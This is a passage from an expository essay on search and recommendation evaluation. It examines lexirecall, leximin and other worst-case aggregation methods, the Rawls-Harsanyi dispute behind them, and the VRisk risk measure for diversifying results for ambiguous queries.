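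Lexirecall determines which of two rankings is better, but not by how much. Researchers usually want a score for each ranking, and Diaz and colleagues show how to build one using a 1997 result by Ronald Yager. Each relevant item contributes (n − p_i)/n, multiplied by a weight that shrinks by a factor of roughly n with each step up from the last relevant item. A difference of one position at a lower item therefore outweighs any combination of differences at the items above it. For n = 1,000 and m = 4, the weights from the last item to the first are about 0.999, 0.001, 0.000001 and 0.000000001. C scores about 0.00099 and D about 0.000002.

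These numbers soon become too small to be useful. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and each relevant item uses up about three of them when n is 1,000, or six when n is a million. The score can reliably distinguish about five relevant items when n is 1,000 and two or three when n is a million, but many TREC requests have over a hundred. Computing the score also requires knowing n, which may be impossible for a collection that is very large or keeps changing. The pairwise comparison doesn't need n, because missing items are at the bottom whatever n is.

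Averaging the score over requests would bring back the problem with TSE. C beats D by about 0.001, but a system that moves the last relevant item from position 1,000 to position 900 on another request gains about 0.1, a hundred times as much. The average would mostly reflect the few requests where some system found every relevant item.

The alternative is to count the requests on which each system wins. This treats every request equally, but the results can be circular. Suppose three systems finish in the order S, T, U on one request, T, U, S on another and U, S, T on a third. Then S beats T, T beats U and U beats S, each on two of the three requests.

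### Tests on search and recommendation data

Diaz and colleagues tested lexirecall on the output of existing search systems and on recommendation data:

| | Search (TREC) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 21 | 15 |
| Requests per dataset | 39 to 249 | 6,005 to 17,564 |
| Systems per dataset | 5 to 110 | 10 or 21 |
| Average relevant items per request | 39 to 1,246 | 2.3 to 18.9 |
| Average list length | 98 to 22,240 | 99 to 2,000 |

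Twelve of the recommendation datasets come from Amazon reviews and cover four product types, with lists of 100, 1,000 and 2,000 items. The other three are MovieLens, LibraryThing and BeerAdvocate, with lists of about 100 items.

When another metric put one ranking ahead of another, Diaz and Mitra checked whether lexirecall did too. Agreement was highest with recall at 1000 and lowest with reciprocal rank and NDCG cut off at ten items. They take this as evidence that lexirecall measures the same thing as existing recall metrics. But for lists of up to 1,000 items, lexirecall must agree with recall at 1000, because it first compares how many relevant items each list contains. Only longer lists test the claim, and on those NDCG agreed with lexirecall about as often as recall at 1000 did, which makes it harder to argue that lexirecall captures something specific to recall.

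Lexirecall tied about as rarely as AP and NDCG, and much less often than recall at 1000 and R-precision. The published article only plots these rates, but Diaz gives figures for lexiprecision on many of the same datasets. They should carry over, since both methods tie only when all the relevant positions match. Lexiprecision's rate was 0.4 percent on the Robust track and at most 5 percent on the other search datasets. It was 3 percent on MovieLens, 16 percent on LibraryThing and 42 percent on BeerAdvocate. In the BeerAdvocate ties, probably neither list contained any beer the user had rated highly, so comparing positions could not separate them.

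Diaz and Mitra also counted how many pairs of systems each method could separate with a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). They ran paired tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, using a binomial test on lexirecall's wins and losses and a t-test on the other metrics' scores. They also used Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test, which compares all the systems together and which they consider the better way to handle many comparisons.

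With long lists, lexirecall separated slightly more pairs of systems than the other recall metrics in the paired tests, and clearly more in Tukey's test. Its advantage in Tukey's test disappeared as the lists got shorter. In recommendation, there may be little room for improvement because thousands of requests make even small differences significant. Diaz found that reciprocal rank, which often produces ties, already separated 80 to 94 percent of system pairs on the three non-Amazon datasets under Tukey's test.

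Counting wins can also lose information. On the 2014 Web track, a version of lexiprecision that counted only wins separated 11.7 percent of pairs under Tukey's test, compared with 18.9 percent for reciprocal rank. A version that kept the size of each difference separated 20 percent.

Finding more significant differences between systems is an improvement only if those differences matter. If two systems return the same number of relevant documents, and the lowest is at position 8,000 in one list and 8,001 in the other, lexirecall counts this as a full win for the first system. Few people would read that far, and fewer would notice having to read one more document.

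Finally, Diaz and Mitra deleted relevance labels at random, leaving at least one per request, and repeated the comparisons. Ties increased about as slowly with lexirecall as with AP and NDCG, and were much more common with recall at 1000 and R-precision. In search, the results from lexirecall, AP and NDCG also stayed about equally close to the original ones. R-precision quickly got worse, while recall at 1000 did about as well as the other three until very few labels were left.

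In recommendation, comparisons of rankings by recall at 1000 and R-precision kept their original results at least as well as comparisons by lexirecall. Diaz and colleagues suspect this is an artefact, because the first two metrics tie on so many pairs that they favour one ranking in only a few, and those may be the easy cases. That is plausible, but the experiment still doesn't show that lexirecall is more reliable for recommendation.

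Random deletion is also a mild test. TREC assessors mostly judge documents that at least one system ranked near the top, so the relevant documents they miss tend to be hard to retrieve. Lexirecall's result is most likely to depend on those documents, and a single missing label can change it. B beats A because Z is at position 5 in B and at 9 in A, but A would win if nobody had labelled Z as relevant.

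This makes lexirecall a poor fit for much recommendation data. The average user in the Amazon data has two or three relevant items, and when a user has only one, lexirecall, AP and reciprocal rank always give the same order. If users really like so few products, lexirecall can add little. If they like many more but haven't rated them, the "worst-off user" is someone who wants the lowest-ranked of the few products with a good rating. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends critically on comprehensive labels. They recommend long lists for any evaluation of recall, and advise against R-precision when lists are short and labels sparse.

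### Could a user study validate it?

None of these experiments involved asking people which ranking served them better. Diaz and colleagues rule out user studies because the needs in question are rare.

In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to define what an evaluation is meant to measure, and to check that it fits the relevant theory, gives stable results, agrees with related measures and predicts what real users experience. Lexirecall does well on definition and theory, and the experiments address stability and agreement. There is no evidence yet on whether it predicts what real users experience.

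Agreement with an existing measure doesn't show that a new method is valid. Thomas and colleagues point out that two measures can correlate because both reflect some third thing, even if neither is valid. They also cite a study by Turpin and Scholer in which mean AP was unrelated to how long people took on a task or how many relevant documents they found. If AP can fail such a test, agreeing with it is weak support for a new method. Stability isn't enough either, since a measure can be consistently wrong.

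Few people in a random sample of users would need only the last relevant item, but researchers can create that situation. They could give patent examiners every relevant patent but one, ask them to find the missing one using one of two rankings, and time them. If one ranking scored higher on AP and the other on lexirecall, the times would show which metric had predicted these examiners' experience. This resembles what Thomas and colleagues call a controlled degradation, in which researchers make a result worse in a known way and check whether the evaluation detects it.

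Such a study could show how far down a list people read, and so whether a difference between positions 8,000 and 8,001 affects the people lexirecall is supposed to protect. It couldn't settle how much the worst-off user should count, because that is an ethical question.

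## When should a system be judged by its worst results?

Lexirecall compares rankings for a single request, but a search engine answers many requests, and it may give good results to everyone who types "salsa" and bad results to everyone who types "jaguar". A search engine's "worst result" can therefore mean the result for the worst-off user of one ranking or for the worst-served request. A researcher can take the worst case at one level and an average at the other, for example by scoring each ranking by AP, which averages over users, and then comparing systems by their lowest AP on any request.

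Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, argues for paying attention to the worst-served requests. He asks how to combine a system's scores on a set of requests, whichever metric is used. Researchers nearly always take the mean, which amounts to average utilitarianism across requests.

Diaz's alternative comes partly from librarianship. Librarians' codes of ethics often include a principle of equal access to information. This principle isn't utilitarian, because a library that turns a few visitors away violates it even if it serves most visitors superbly. He also cites Johannes Britz, who used Rawls's theory to argue for measuring access to information by the service that the worst-served people get.

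Diaz wants researchers to report worst-case results alongside the mean. He writes that a company that maximizes engagement may reasonably judge its system by the mean, while a provider committed to equal access may care more about the worst case.

The worst-served request doesn't always identify the worst-served person, though. In recommendation data it usually does, because each request usually stands for one user. In TREC data, a request is a test topic. A system may do badly on it because the topic is hard, and a person who sent that request could have sent nine others that went well.

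### Combining the scores

The Pareto property is a basic requirement for any way of combining scores. If one system does at least as well as another on every request, and better on at least one, it must rank higher. The mean meets this requirement, but the minimum doesn't, because it ties a system with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 with one that has scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores, so it ranks the first system higher.

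The mean and the difference principle can conflict. Suppose system P scores 1, 0 and 0 on three requests, and system Q scores 0.3 on each. P has the higher mean (0.333 against 0.3), but Q has the higher minimum (0.3 against 0). No method can agree with both measures, so a researcher has to choose between them.

Diaz checks several existing measures for these properties:

| Measure | How it combines the scores | Pareto property | Difference principle |
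|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | adds them and divides by their number | yes | no |
| Minimum | takes the lowest | no | yes |
| Leximin | compares the lowest, then the next-lowest, and so on | yes | yes |
| Geometric mean | multiplies them and takes the n-th root, for n requests | yes | no |
| Lower-quartile area | averages the running means of the lowest quarter, starting from the lowest score | no | no |

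The geometric mean puts more weight on low scores, but high ones can still make up for them. Scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher geometric mean (0.448) than three scores of 0.25, even though their lowest score is worse. The lower-quartile area doesn't change when scores improve in the top three quarters of requests, and a gain elsewhere in the bottom quarter can outweigh a fall in the lowest score.

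Diaz also considers the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. On that measure, three scores of 0.5 rank above scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, although nobody is better off.

### What leximin measures in practice

A system's lowest score on any request is nearly useless for comparing real systems, because most systems fail completely on at least one request and so have a minimum of zero. In the passage-ranking task of TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, 83 percent of the systems tied on their lowest NDCG over the first ten results.

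Diaz compared leximin with the other measures on 24 TREC datasets and three recommendation datasets. He used Kendall's τ, a correlation between two orderings that is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. These are some of his results, with AP as the score for each request:

| Dataset | Systems | Systems tied on the minimum | Leximin and minimum | Leximin and geometric mean | Leximin and mean |
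|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 | 110 | 54 | 0.882 | 0.665 | 0.474 |
| Deep Learning documents 2021 | 66 | 21 | 0.975 | 0.520 | 0.210 |
| MovieLens | 21 | 21 | – | 0.752 | 0.676 |
| BeerAdvocate | 21 | 21 | – | 0.857 | 0.771 |
| LibraryThing | 21 | 21 | – | 0.952 | 0.914 |

Leximin compares systems by their minimum first and looks further only to break ties, so it can't disagree with the minimum. The correlation between the two is 0.882 rather than 1 only because so many systems tie on the minimum. Diaz and Mitra take this high correlation as evidence that leximin measures what it should, but it follows from how leximin is defined.

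On Robust 2004, leximin and the mean have a correlation of 0.474, which means that they order about 26 percent of system pairs differently. In the three TREC tracks that Diaz plots, one system drops from 6th place by the mean to 36th by leximin, and another rises from 31st to 9th. On LibraryThing, the two methods disagree on only nine of the 210 pairs.

When every system scores zero on some requests, leximin ranks the system with fewer zeros higher, because that system's scores turn positive sooner as the comparison moves up from the bottom. With NDCG over the first ten results, a zero means that none of those results was relevant. Leximin then ranks systems by how many requests had no relevant result in the top ten, and uses the remaining scores only to break ties. This explains why leximin's correlation with success at ten (the share of requests with a relevant item in the top ten) is 0.987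 with that metric on Robust 2004.

Counting failures is sensible and less fragile than using the minimum. If every system fails on a garbled query, each gets one more zero and the comparison doesn't change. But one extra failure still decides the result, however well a system does on everything else. A system with perfect scores on 248 requests and a zero on one ranks below a system that scores 0.001 on all 249.

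Researchers have long worried about whether such small differences mean anything. NIST's *Overview* of the 2004 Robust track gives its goal as making retrieval more consistent by focusing on topics where systems do poorly. Ellen Voorhees, who coordinated the track, pointed out that scores on the worst topics are small by definition, which makes them hard to distinguish from noise (Voorhees, 2004). She found that two measures that emphasize a system's worst topics were less stable than the usual ones, with a margin of error that was large compared with the differences between systems. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Robust Track* (Voorhees, 2004), she reported that the geometric mean was more stable with the same number of topics and still seemed to give poor topics suitable emphasis.

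Diaz accepts that leximin "is not statistical by definition", and his experiments don't test whether it would rank the systems the same way on a new sample of requests. The large differences between the rankings by mean and by leximin could therefore be partly noise.

### A gain of one millionth

The main objection applies to both levels, but it is easiest to see in a single ranking. Suppose a collection has 1,000 items, four of them relevant. Ranking F has them at positions 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. Ranking G has them at 996, 997, 998 and 999. Lexirecall puts G ahead of F because G's last relevant item is one position higher.

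With AP as the metric, the worst-off of the 15 possible users scores 1/1,000 in F and 1/999 in G, a gain of about one millionth. Each of the other 14 scores at least 0.167 in F but at most 0.0026 in G.

The example requires a system that returns almost the whole collection. If each system returned only its top 100 items, pessimistic imputation would put F's missing item at position 1,000 and G's four missing items at positions 997 to 1,000, and F would win. Short lists therefore limit how bad the trade can get but don't rule it out.

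Philosophers and economists have argued about such trades for decades. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied to Rawls that maximin would lead to absurd decisions. He also objected that Rawls's theory would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good fortune, such as health or talent. The 14 users whom F serves well are in much the same position.

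Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Harsanyi thought they should treat every place as equally likely and maximize their expected utility, which leads to average utilitarianism. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 15 users would expect an AP of 0.569 from F and 0.0016 from G.

Diaz introduces the difference principle by writing that people who don't know what they will receive would rationally choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Harsanyi rejects this step, which is a serious problem for this way of introducing the principle. Rawls's separate reasons for maximin as a standard of fairness would be a stronger basis.

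Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about more than decision theory. Rawls excluded probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi used equal probabilities to model an impersonal point of view. Unlike either of their imagined choosers, a search company often has logs that show what people are likely to want. Because it can't then plead ignorance, it needs a moral reason to ignore those probabilities.

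### Bad labels and outliers

A worst-case measure is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. Suppose an assessor accidentally labelled the irrelevant item at position 1,000 in F as relevant. F correctly ranked the item last, but now loses to G because of the wrong label. F's AP would fall too, but it would still be 0.751.

Diaz and colleagues raise a similar objection to Rocchio's recall error, which is based on the average position of the relevant items. They note that it can be sensitive to outliers at very low ranks, which are common even in moderately sized collections. The objection is stronger against lexirecall, because a single outlier can decide the whole comparison instead of being one of m values in an average.

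Their advice on graded labels makes this worse. Some assessors grade items instead of marking them yes or no, and give higher grades to items likely to satisfy more people. Diaz and colleagues recommend counting every item that has any chance of satisfying someone as relevant, because ranking by grade favours popular needs over rare ones. This follows from their concern for minorities, but it means the items with the most doubtful labels can determine which ranking wins.

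### Softening the worst case

The simplest reply to these objections is to report leximin next to the mean. Anyone who saw both would notice that G is a terrible ranking. But researchers would still have to decide what to do when the two disagree, which happens for about a quarter of system pairs on Robust 2004.

Diaz also proposes smoothed leximin, which replaces single scores with sums of k neighbouring scores. It first compares systems by the sum of their k lowest scores, then moves up one score at a time until the sums differ. With k = 1 this is ordinary leximin, and when k equals the number of requests it gives the same order as the mean.

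The two lowest scores add up to 0 for P (1, 0, 0) and 0.6 for Q (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so Q still wins at k = 2. P wins only at k = 3. Smoothing changes the result at a smaller k when the worst score is less typical. A system with scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0 loses to one with three scores of 0.1 under ordinary leximin, but wins at k = 2, by 0.25 to 0.2. Smoothed leximin keeps the Pareto property for every k. Diaz doesn't say how to choose k, and presents the method as a first step towards a statistical treatment.

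Another of his experiments, run for a different purpose, suggests a simple remedy. As he rounded AP scores on Robust 2004 more coarsely, leximin's order approached the mean's. If we round the scores of the 15 users in F and G to three decimal places, the worst-off users tie at 0.001. The next-lowest score is 0.168 in F and 0.001 in G, so leximin ranks F higher. Rounding prevents differences that nobody would notice from deciding the order, but someone has to choose how coarsely to round.

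### Averaging over the worst-served fraction

In *Diversification as Risk Minimization* (2025), Takehi, Diaz and Sakai go further and reject the pure worst case as the standard for ranking results for a single ambiguous request. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the car or the animal, and they call each of these an intent. Optimizing for the worst-served intent would let an intent with a 0.0001 percent chance determine the ranking, and they argue that a system shouldn't lower its average usefulness for that. They cite both the recall paper and *Pessimistic Evaluation* as examples of worst-case methods.

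Takehi and colleagues are just as critical of averages. Search researchers have long tried to diversify results so that a popular intent doesn't crowd out the others. Many of their metrics score a ranking for each intent, then average those scores, weighted by the intents' probabilities. Takehi and colleagues show that this often achieves nothing. If the score is the average relevance of the documents shown, averaging over intents first gives the same number as averaging over documents first, so the "diversity" metric is identical to an ordinary relevance metric.

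Metrics that don't simply add up documents can fail too. Suppose 51 percent of people want the car and 49 percent want the animal, and the system shows two documents, each relevant to only one intent. These are the scores on NDCG weighted by intent:

| Documents shown | NDCG for the car | NDCG for the animal | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two about the car | 1 | 0 | 0.510 |
| Car, then animal | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.502 |
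| Two about the animal | 0 | 1 | 0.490 |

The highest average goes to the ranking that gives 49 percent of people nothing. (The paper prints 0.600 and 0.400 for the two one-sided rankings, which would fit a 60/40 split, but the order is the same.)

The proposed alternative, VRisk, adapts a measure of financial risk called conditional value at risk. The loss for an intent is the gap between a target score and the score that the ranking gives that intent, or zero if the ranking reaches the target. By default, the target is the best score any ranking could give that intent. VRisk is the average loss over the worst-served fraction β of the probability:

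VRisk = min over ζ of [ζ + (1/β) × Σ Pr(c) × max(0, loss(c) − ζ)]

Pr(c) is the probability of intent c, and the best ζ is the loss at the edge of the worst-served fraction. If an intent lies across that edge, only part of its probability counts. VRisk is the ordinary expected loss when β = 1 and becomes the loss of the worst-served intent as β approaches 0.

With β = 0.1, showing two documents about the car has a VRisk of 1, because the worst-served tenth of users all want the animal and get nothing relevant. Showing one document about each has a VRisk of 0.613, so it is the better choice here and for any β below 0.98.

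If we add an intent with a 0.0001 percent chance, and a ranking gives it a loss of 1 and every other intent a loss of 0.2, the worst-case loss is 1. VRisk at β = 0.1 is only 0.200008, because the added intent is too rare to affect it much.

When the score is average relevance, the default target can make an intent with no relevant results count as better served than one with five. If only one document in the collection serves an intent, the best possible average over ten results is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a ranking that omits the document has a loss of only 0.1. An intent with ten good documents, five of them shown, has a loss of 0.5. NDCG avoids this problem because its best score is 1 for every intent.

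### How much does protection cost?

Finding the ranking with the lowest VRisk is computationally hard, so Takehi and colleagues use a greedy method, VRisker. It fills the list from the top, each time adding the document that lowers VRisk most, and breaks ties using the weighted average. They prove that VRisker achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction in risk for metrics that add up documents' contributions.

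They tested it on 95 queries from the Japanese search collection NTCIR INTENT-2, 50 queries from TREC's 2012 Web track, and 42,902 MovieLens users, with film genres as intents. They compared it with sorting by relevance alone and with several established diversification methods.

At β = 0.05, VRisker had 20 to 30 percent less loss in the worst-served fraction than sorting by relevance, but its average performance was 3 to 5 percent lower. At β = 0.8, it reduced the loss by 2 or 3 percent with almost no drop in average performance. The best result came from lists of 25 documents on INTENT-2, where risk fell by 33 percent and average performance by 2 percent. The older diversification methods were mostly no safer than sorting by relevance.

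With a lower target, protecting every intent reduced average performance even less. When the target was 20 percent of each intent's best score, VRisker met it for every intent with average performance at or near the maximum. On the Web and MovieLens data, the same was true at 40 percent. For many systems, guaranteeing a minimum may be a more attractive aim than doing as much as possible for the worst-off.

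These figures show what trade-offs are possible when a system is given the documents relevant to each intent, as VRisker was. The main measure of success was also the one VRisker was built to optimize. The comparison didn't include a pure worst-case method, so it doesn't show how much performance a system would lose by catering to rare intents in practice. The Web data couldn't have shown this at the default β of 0.1, because its queries have six intents on average, which the researchers treated as equally likely. The worst-served tenth therefore usually falls within a single intent, which makes VRisk the same as the worst case.

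VRisk also needs more information than lexirecall. Someone has to list the intents, which the method assumes don't overlap, and estimate how likely each one is. Language models can help, but Takehi and colleagues warn that the models' estimates can be biased and usually need checking against logs or human judgments. When the researchers added random noise to the probabilities, every method became riskier, though VRisker stayed the safest.

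Lexirecall needs only relevance labels, which is an advantage in patent search, where nobody can say in advance how likely each patent is to be the one that matters, and missing it could be very costly. A web search engine with millions of logged queries has much less reason to give a one-in-a-million need the same weight as a common one. But its logs may underrepresent the needs of people the system has served badly, because some of them will have stopped searching.
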